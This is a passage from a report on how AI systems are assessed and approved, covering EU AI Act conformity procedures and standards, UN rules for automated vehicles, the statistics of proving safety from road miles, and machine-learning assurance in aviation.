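The technical file, described in Annex IV, covers the system's intended purpose, its design, where its training data came from, test results and known limitations. It also includes the risk management file, the standards the provider followed and the plan for monitoring the system after release. Where the provider didn't follow a harmonised standard, it has to describe what it did instead. Small and mid-sized companies will be able to use a shorter form, which notified bodies must accept. The Act doesn't require an assurance case, but one of the kind AMLAS produces would be useful here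 because it explains how the many documents Annex IV asks for support the conclusion.

### Who assesses the system

Most stand-alone systems follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines the technical file to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. No outsider takes part and nobody issues a certificate, so in this report's vocabulary the ranking software has undergone conformity assessment but not certification.

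Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and, separately, the technical file. This is a much closer examination than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The notified body can have full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters only when other ways of checking have proved insufficient. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

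Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones can need assessment by a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions, where the law allows such uses. The provider can choose internal control instead if it has fully applied harmonised standards for the Act's requirements, or common specifications that the Commission has written in their place. If the standards don't exist or the provider has applied only part of them, it has to go to a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's role.

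| System | Who assesses it | Certificate | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, not biometric (such as hiring, exam scoring or credit scoring) | Provider | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric, with standards fully applied | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | Up to 4 years, if a notified body assesses it | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric, with standards missing or partly applied | Notified body | Up to 4 years | 2 December 2027 |
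| Part of a product such as a medical device, lift or toy | Whoever the product law requires | Up to 5 years, where a notified body issues one | 2 August 2028 |
| Part of a vehicle, aircraft or machine | Whoever the sector's own law requires | Depends on that law | Set by that law |

Article 44 limits a certificate's validity to four or five years. A notified body can renew the certificate for further periods of the same length, but only after reassessing the system. It can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time.

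In 2026, the European Union made the AI Office, a department of the Commission, responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment but must have a notified body carry it out, at the provider's expense. Few stand-alone systems need a third-party assessment, so this will mostly affect biometric tools.

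### AI inside regulated products

A manufacturer whose product already needs approval follows only the procedure in the product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The assessor must also examine the quality management system, and has the same powers as under Annex VII to see data, run tests and, if necessary, inspect the model. The medical device notified body would assess the X-ray tool against both sets of rules.

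Until 2026 there was some doubt about which route applied to systems that fall into both groups. Annex III lists triage systems for emergency patients, so a tool that moves suspected collapsed-lung cases to the front of an emergency department's queue might count as both stand-alone and embedded. Under the amended Article 43, such systems follow the product law. This is good for patients, because the stand-alone route would have let the maker do its own assessment.

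Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI to such a product can still do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

The Commission must also identify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and can then stop the overlapping parts of the AI Act from applying. The regulation sets the deadline for this at 2 August 2027, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives it as 2 August 2028.

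Vehicles and aircraft were always outside this arrangement, and their regulators apply the AI Act's ideas through their own rules. Machinery was also moved outside it in 2026, and the Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Declaring, marking and registering

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. It names the system, states that the system meets the requirements and identifies any notified body involved. A product that falls under several EU laws needs only one declaration. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for compliance. The provider must keep the declaration and the technical file for ten years.

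The provider then affixes the CE mark, which for software can be digital. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the mark. A hospital buying the ranking software would see a CE mark with no number, which means the maker itself has declared that the software complies.

The last step before sale is to register stand-alone systems in an EU database. Most entries are public, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Countries register critical infrastructure systems nationally. Products such as the X-ray tool don't need registering in the EU database unless they also fall under Annex III.

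### Why the dates moved

The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products a year later. The European Union postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons. The standards were late, so providers would have had to meet broad legal requirements without agreed methods. Member states were also late in setting up their authorities and assessment arrangements. A country can't designate a notified body until it has an authority to examine applicants, so this second delay also holds up assessors.

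The preamble doesn't give the number of bodies that countries have designated. A total would be a poor guide, because the 2026 regulation divides designations by product and technology. To assess the X-ray tool, a body would need one code for AI in medical devices and another for machine learning that processes images. A body competent to assess facial recognition would have the second code but not the first. Countries notify the Commission of each designation, and the Commission publishes it in the NANDO database, where a provider should check that a body's designation covers its type of system.

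To avoid a shortage of notified bodies, the regulation lets those already working under product laws assess AI in those products, provided that an authority has checked their independence and technical competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the requirements for products begin to apply. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying. If the preamble's limit applies, the arrangement will help little with assessing AI in products, and the bodies will need their new designations before the summer of 2028.

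The later dates also help companies with systems already on the market. A stand-alone system sold before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, selling a single unit also exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell one copy of its ranking software in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without assessing it. This avoids forcing companies to recall products that were legal when released, but it also gives them a reason to leave old models unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so providers selling to public hospitals would benefit less.

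### EN 18286 and the missing standards

A harmonised standard turns the Act's broad requirements into more specific ones. Following it is voluntary, but a provider that does so has a presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that doubts the provider's compliance then has to overcome that presumption. In May 2023, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards.

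EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first of these standards to appear. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for how organisations that provide AI systems in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system.

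Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the drafters designed the draft standard prEN 18286 to cover Article 17 comprehensively. A provider of ranking software that follows the standard still has to show by other means that the software itself meets Articles 9 to 15.

The presumption of conformity in Article 40 refers to the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's standardisation request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. However, the 2026 regulation refers to a presumption for providers' obligations, which include Article 17, and the Commission has cited the standard on the same understanding. A court would probably accept this, but the text could be clearer.

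Like the older ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 concerns an organisation's procedures. BSI (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act and found several gaps. The standard has no equivalent of the duties to plan for conformity assessment, report serious incidents or communicate with authorities and notified bodies. It covers verification and data management, but partly through optional controls. It also evaluates how the organisation performs, whereas the Act requires the provider to monitor each system after release.

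The two standards also differ in purpose, because a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate manages AI risks in light of its own objectives, while EN 18286 is meant to help providers comply with a law that protects other people. BSI presents the new standard as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement. BSI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but the view seems right. A company that already has the certificate can reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate doesn't establish that the company meets Article 17.

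The standards that concern the system itself, on risk management, data, robustness and cybersecurity, are further behind. None of them had been cited in the Official Journal when the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the technical board of CEN and CENELEC took two decisions in autumn 2025 to help the responsible committee, JTC 21, deliver the standards.

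The gap in standards affects providers unequally. The maker of the ranking software can use internal control without any standards, but it has to justify its own methods. A maker of facial recognition software can't choose internal control until standards or common specifications cover the requirements, and EN 18286 alone doesn't cover them.

### Objections to the arrangement

The most obvious objection to self-assessment is that nobody outside the company has to review the ranking software's documentation before the software is used on applicants. The Act's preamble justifies this as an initial arrangement, on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety and that stand-alone systems pose different kinds of risk. Regulators can inspect the documentation later and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching their duties. The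 Commission can also extend notified-body assessment to other stand-alone systems without new legislation from Parliament.

The defence is persuasive for the first few years, because compulsory outside assessment would mean little while countries are still designating assessors, and it could have delayed the requirements further. It is less persuasive as a permanent answer, because fines deter companies only if somebody notices the breach. When software misses a collapsed lung, the error usually comes to light as the patient gets worse, but rejected applicants rarely learn that software misjudged them, let alone that it misjudges people like them more often.

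Critics also object that the Act leaves others to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl's complaint about missing figures applies here, though a single figure for exam scoring, credit and border control would make little sense. In a white paper on the AI Act's standards, Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards specify the process and the evidence, and that separate profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria.

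That would suit the X-ray tool, since radiologists could help decide how many missed cases are tolerable. The 2026 regulation is a step toward this, since it requires the Commission to request joint standards for the AI Act and the product laws, but only for regulated products. Hiring and credit-scoring systems are not covered by a product law and usually have no outside assessor, so the provider may still set the threshold, run the test and judge the result.

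If standards do settle such questions, it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the complaint was about how the Commission makes sure that the standards bodies work openly and include the public's interests.

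The European Commission (2025) had already replied to the campaigners that consumer, trade union, children's rights and equality groups were taking part, far more than for other product safety laws, and that it was strongly involved. One of these groups, the consumer organisation ANEC, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that could comment on the draft. Commenting is a weaker right than voting, which is reserved for national standards bodies.

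The Commission's position has also been unclear. It stressed its involvement in January 2025, but MLex's *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards* reports that it later said it wasn't responsible for how the standards were drafted. Both statements can be true, since the Commission requests and reviews standards that others write, but together they leave outsiders with nobody to ask why a draft changed. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents.

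The European Ombudsman's inquiry found no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that it had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still stressed that measures with such a large role in applying EU law need a transparent process. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her request to the Commission on 27 November. The request came too late to affect EN 18286, but the standards on risk management, data and robustness will have more influence on what counts as an acceptable system, and there is still time to make the work on any that remain in draft more transparent.

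## Approving automated vehicles

The EU AI Act leaves vehicles to vehicle regulators, who can now draw on two international instruments for automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted both on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also serves countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both instruments cover cars that sometimes need a human to take over and cars that never do, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

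### The same requirements with different legal force

The instruments share their technical basis but belong to separate treaties. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 treaty, so a manufacturer with Japanese approval could sell the same vehicle in the EU without a second approval. The 1998 treaty has no such arrangement.

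| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who judges the vehicle | An approval authority, before sale | Whoever national law names, which may be the manufacturer |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | None until a country writes it into its own law |
| Where countries are likely to use it | EU, Japan, South Korea, UK | Canada, China, possibly the US |

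Despite the June vote, Regulation 185 can't take effect before about 30 January 2027. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the treaty's members have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had said in June that the new rules would be in force in roughly a month.

The GTR's effect depends on what each country does next. China's representative said the country has a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions, according to a session report reproduced in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wrote in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that members are expected to start a domestic process, and to explain in writing if they can't incorporate the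 text. The law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the US almost certainly won't adopt the GTR. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the draft GTR set no numerical performance limits. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

Approval also doesn't determine where a vehicle may drive. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds its own authorisation and licensing to the international requirements, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026).

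### What the manufacturer submits

Under both instruments, the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads. The EU's own rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), show in more detail how such an assessment can work.

The safety management system covers how the company designs, tests, releases and monitors its vehicles, and what it requires of suppliers. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The certificate resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, except that it is compulsory and only one part of the approval.

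In the safety case, the manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk within its operational domain, such as certain streets, below a certain speed, without snow. The EU authority spot-checks the argument, rather than checking every line, to see whether the reasoning is logical and whether the manufacturer built what it described. It then chooses tests based on what it found. Testers also deliberately create faults, for instance by sending a false signal to one unit, and check whether the car responds as the manufacturer predicted. If the authority is satisfied, it accepts the residual risk for entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

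Simulation, track and road tests compensate for each other's weaknesses. A simulator can run a dangerous cut-in ten thousand times with small variations. A track test uses real tyres and sensors, but the traffic is staged. Tests on public roads expose the vehicle to situations that nobody anticipated, but serious ones occur too rarely for testers to rely on road tests alone.

The UN instruments assume that a car does not change its driving by learning on the road, which removes one of the problems that Adelard identified in machine learning. Another remains in some newer designs, in which a single AI model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan has asked regulators to consider whether these "end-to-end" systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause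 of a crash. A manufacturer could still test such a system, but would be less able to explain in its safety case why the system works.

### Checking the simulation

A simulation result is only useful if the real car would have behaved the same way. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to state what the simulator is for, show that it is valid for each kind of scenario, and compare its results with physical tests. Assessors also check whether the simulator's data and algorithms are sound and whether its operators know how to use it.

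Suppose a simulated car stops two metres short of a pedestrian on a wet road. Testers repeat the manoeuvre 20 times on a wet track, and the real car needs up to three metres more to stop than the simulator predicted. The simulation then doesn't show that the real car would stop in time, because the error can be larger than the two-metre margin. If the simulator had never been wrong by more than half a metre, its result would be good evidence for that manoeuvre and similar ones.

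It is hard to decide what counts as similar when comparing simulated results with physical ones. Manufacturers most need simulation for scenes they can't safely stage, where they also have the fewest physical results for comparison. A simulator may reproduce braking accurately but get the camera images subtly wrong, and a trained model may react to differences that a person wouldn't notice. Simulated pedestrians also behave only as programmed or as the source data allows. The EU therefore doesn't let simulation replace its required physical tests.

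### What a "competent and careful" driver demands

The UN instruments require automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average human crash rate, which includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, asleep or texting.

The EU's 2022 rules instead define unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. This comparison doesn't exclude bad drivers, but it applies both to the vehicle's overall record and to each safety-relevant scenario. A car that had far fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers but hit more cyclists could pass the overall comparison and fail the one for cyclist collisions.

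"Careful driver" is hard to define numerically. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the phrase as a general concept and has manufacturers explain how they apply it. They can model a reference driver with a given reaction time and braking force, then check whether the automated car avoids every collision that this driver would avoid. They can also list what careful drivers do, such as slowing down beside parked cars that could hide a child, and check that the car does the same. A third option is to select the drivers they consider careful from crash data.

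The guidance does not treat any of these as better than the others, but the choice can decide whether a car meets the standard. At 50 km/h, a reference driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 metres before braking, while one who takes 0.75 seconds travels about 10 metres. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at a distance where only the quicker driver could stop. A car that hits the pedestrian would still meet the standard if its manufacturer had chosen the slower driver, but not if it had chosen the quicker one. An authority therefore has to examine the reference driver as closely as the car.

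### Why road miles cannot settle the matter

The most natural test would be to put the cars on the road and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long this would take, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

The calculation is the one behind the 598 collapsed lungs, with miles in place of patients. If deaths occur at random at a rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% gives:

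m = ln(20) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Like the zero-miss test in the hospital, this test usually fails good systems. A car twice as safe as the benchmark would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

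Other benchmarks can require more miles. If a third of deaths involved reckless drivers who covered few of the miles, the careful drivers' rate would be about 0.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and the required distance would rise to about 410 million miles. The EU regulation suggests one death per ten million hours as a possible criterion. At 25 miles an hour, showing this would take about 750 million miles without a death.

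These distances seemed out of reach in 2016, but robotaxi fleets have since grown. Waymo, an American company, had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025 and 127 million by September 2025. At the pace of those eight months, it would pass 275 million in early 2027, or sooner if the fleet kept growing.

Injuries are common enough to provide evidence sooner than deaths do. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. They work for Waymo, and serious crashes were few, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The study is still strong evidence that this service was safer than ordinary driving where it operated. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes may differ from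 those that only injure people, and because only 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance at the human benchmark rate.

Counting deaths also requires deciding which ones to include. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. Under a rule of no deaths in any crash involving the fleet, Waymo would have failed because of this crash, even though its car was stopped.

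Even if a fleet drives enough miles, most of them come after approval, when the public has already taken the risk. They also come from many software versions. If a fleet drives nine million miles a month and gets new software every two months, each version covers 18 million miles, with 0.2 deaths expected at the benchmark rate. The older miles are relevant to the new version only if the safety case includes an argument that the changes didn't make it worse.

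Near misses could help because they are more frequent than crashes. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 used recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the recordings come from human drivers, and an automated car that can safely follow more closely might look dangerous by this measure.

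### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

An authority that receives a safety case of several thousand pages needs a way to notice what is missing. UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation behind the UL mark, helps with this by providing a long list of what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, from sensor faults and maintenance to how passengers behave. The first edition appeared in 2020, and the third, in March 2023, added material on automated trucks.

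The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test. It grades its items by how freely a developer may omit them. Mandatory items can't be skipped, but a developer can omit a highly recommended one if it records a good reason. If the list mentions people in wheelchairs and the safety case does not, the assessor can ask why. The developer could justify the omission by explaining that the vehicle only operates inside a closed mine, but not by saying it hadn't thought of wheelchair users.

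UL 4600 is better for finding omissions than for judging the quality of the evidence provided. A developer could address every item in the standard with weak evidence. The standard requires an independent assessment partly for that reason, but the assessor has to know enough to recognise weak evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It builds on two older standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable, and ISO 21448 covers failures without a fault, such as a working camera system that doesn't recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box. A trained model can fail in the second way. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out how developers can derive safety requirements for the model, manage its data, test it and argue that the result is safe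 enough. Much of this overlaps with AMLAS.

The Netherlands has proposed going further and adding an AI management system to the UN rules for vehicles. It would govern data, model development and changes through the company's procedures, so that each model update wouldn't need new approval. That would save a lot of work, but as with ISO/IEC 42001, a company could follow its procedures correctly and still release a worse model.

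### An outside review of a robotaxi service

The robotaxi company Cruise shows what an outside review can find, though the review came after a crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise published their findings in January 2024.

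Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. An attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. A test that counted only avoided collisions could have missed this failure, because it happened after the collision. The UN's careful driver is a better standard here, provided that it is also applied to what the driver does after a collision.

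Exponent investigated only one crash, and the company under investigation chose and paid both firms. Passengers could not learn from the firms' reports whether the service as a whole was acceptably safe. To determine that, auditors would have to examine the safety case, the operating data and the remote staff, and publish enough for outsiders to see which software version and which streets the audit covered.

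### Flexible approval or fixed tests

The UN instruments rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative told WP.29 in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The EU's 2022 regulation contains more of the latter. One covers a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than:

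v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

In this formula, v is the difference in speed, β is the car's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it takes to start emergency braking, and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking force. With the regulation's values for an ordinary car and a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. For a shuttle whose standing passengers would fall if it braked hard, the limit is 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres.

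Like any fixed limit, this one is easy to check, and two authorities should reach the same answer. But the rule covers only the scenarios written into it, and developers can tune a car to them. It also contains value judgements that can be mistaken for physical facts, such as how hard a shuttle may brake. Even the EU lets manufacturers depart from its parameters if they document their assumptions and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

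Flexible approval can cover situations that no list contains, but much depends on the authority. Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer could apply in whichever country has the least demanding assessors and then sell in the others. The text also leaves room for disagreement. The UK has pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. WP.29's experts have set up workshops to compare interpretations, which should help, although a lenient authority doesn't have to change its mind.

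The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, welcomed the instruments with reservations. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology". He wanted regulators to watch real-world results closely and change the rules as evidence accumulates. He also warned that a car's ability to drive doesn't ensure its owner knows when to take over, and that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the system is driving.

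Pass-or-fail tests could partly address the point about users, though none of this is a request for such tests. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that the car keep control until the handover is complete and bring itself to a safe stop if the user isn't ready in time. A tester could check both requirements in an afternoon with volunteers.

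The best arrangement is probably fixed tests as a minimum, with a safety case for everything else. The EU's rules for automated valet parking come close to this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h, requires them to avoid colliding with anything in their path, and has the approval authority set pass-or-fail criteria for a list of scenarios. The manufacturer still has to submit its safety concept. A nearly complete list of tests is easier to write for a car park than for a city.

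The EU still limits registrations of other driverless vehicles to 1,500 per type per year. The cap comes from rules for small production runs, but it also limits the harm from a mistaken approval. If a manufacturer registered 1,500 robotaxis at the start of each year and each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet's total would pass 275 million miles early in the third year. The authority would have a substantial road record before it had to decide whether to approve tens of thousands of cars.

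## Approving machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control

Aviation standards bodies are drafting a limit on machine learning that depends on how much harm a failure could do, whereas the EU limits driverless vehicles by number. An airliner could use machine learning for functions whose failure would make a flight harder to manage, but not for those whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The standard is late, and Brazil's regulator has meanwhile approved a system with neural networks that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway.

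### How severity sets the amount of evidence

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. The worst plausible effect determines the design assurance level, from A to E:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour for airliners | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
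| B | Hazardous: a few people seriously hurt or killed, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

The last column uses the same zero-failure calculation as the X-ray test, at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need three years to reach the level C figure and 30,000 years for level A.

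Developers of flight software rely mostly on evidence of how they built it. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C and 71 at level A. From level C upwards, developers trace each requirement to the code and back, and show that their tests ran every statement in the program.

A neural network can pass that last check without the reviewer learning much. Its program mostly multiplies and adds, so processing any single image runs nearly every statement. What the network does depends on its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Bas Gouverneur explained in *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, that there are millions of them, too many for a person to trace how each affects the output. He was then chief executive of Daedalean, a Swiss company that wants to certify a neural network that detects other aircraft.

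### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work that gives confidence that a team has found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model will perform well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. EASA and Daedalean worked out the steps in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project, which used a traffic detector as its example.

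Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and tests up the right. The diagram for machine learning is a W because developers verify the model twice, once after training and again on the computer that will run it in flight.

The first step is to set the requirements and the operational domain. For a traffic detector, the domain might be daylight flight below a certain altitude with a given camera and a minimum visibility. The team then collects and labels matching data and divides it into separate sets for training, choosing between models and final testing. Gouverneur told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company was flying over Europe and the US to gather footage of terrain ranging from deserts to mountains.

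Before training starts, the team decides which types of model to try, how to measure them and how to choose between them. It then trains the candidates, selects one and runs it on the test set. The model's failures matter as much as its score because they go into the safety assessment. If the detector mostly misses gliders against white cloud, engineers need to know how often pilots will meet that situation. Cima and colleagues caution that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantees. AMLAS addresses this problem by hiding the verification data.

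The second half of the W begins when engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. They check its memory use and speed, and recheck its accuracy. Slower processing can delay a warning even when the model's outputs are unchanged. Suppose the detector needs five frames to confirm another aircraft, and processes ten frames a second on a workstation but only two in flight. Confirmation then takes 2.5 seconds instead of half a second. Two light aircraft closing at 160 knots would be about 165 metres nearer when the warning came.

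The next step is an independent check that the team used its data correctly throughout and that the data matched the requirements. Finally, engineers test the whole system against its original requirements.

The safety assessment also has to cover the conventional software around the network. A tracker that combines several frames can make up for some of the network's misses, but engineers can easily overestimate this benefit by assuming that the misses are independent. Under that assumption, a network that misses a glider in 10% of frames would miss it in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 times, but a glider in front of a white cloud may be invisible in all five. Cima and colleagues therefore include tracking in the safety assessment. They also include a monitor that detects images unlike those in the training data, because the test results give little assurance about the network's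 performance on such images.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Two bodies that write aerospace standards, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the seventh draft.

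The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which developers treat as a single unit for assurance. It consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. In a traffic detector, it would include the code that crops and shrinks each camera image, because a mistake in that code changes what the network receives. The cockpit display would not be part of the constituent and would follow the ordinary software standard. This boundary lets aviation keep its existing rules for everything else, and it stops developers from verifying only the network and overlooking the code that prepares its input.

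The number of objectives and the evidence required for them depend on how severe a failure would be, as with conventional software. But if the hazard assessment puts the machine learning constituent above level C, the developer can't use the standard. Air traffic control systems have equivalent ceilings under their own scales. SAE International and EUROCAE justify the ceiling on the grounds that the technology is new and a ceiling limits the damage an unforeseen weakness could do.

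The first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. It defers reinforcement learning to a second issue and leaves out human factors and information security.

According to the presentation, an installed model is software that is either correct or incorrect. A correct model can still make errors, because safety here means meeting agreed performance thresholds with an accepted error rate. For example, a detector that missed 3% of gliders would be correct if its requirements allowed it to miss 5%.

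SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but the first SAE ballot alone had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a new target of the third quarter of 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026. The standard's companion report on use cases isn't due until June 2027, so the first developers to follow the standard may have to work without the report.

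### EASA's proposed rules

In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) classifies AI into four levels by the role it leaves to people. Level 0 systems automatically gather and analyze information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example with a warning. Level 2 systems make some decisions or take some actions themselves under human oversight. At Level 3, called advanced automation, people have little or no part in real time.

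These levels don't measure danger, so developers need to classify a system by the severity of a failure as well as by the human role. A late warning from a Level 1 system could contribute to a fatal accident, while a Level 3 system that counted birds around a closed airfield could fail without hurting anyone.

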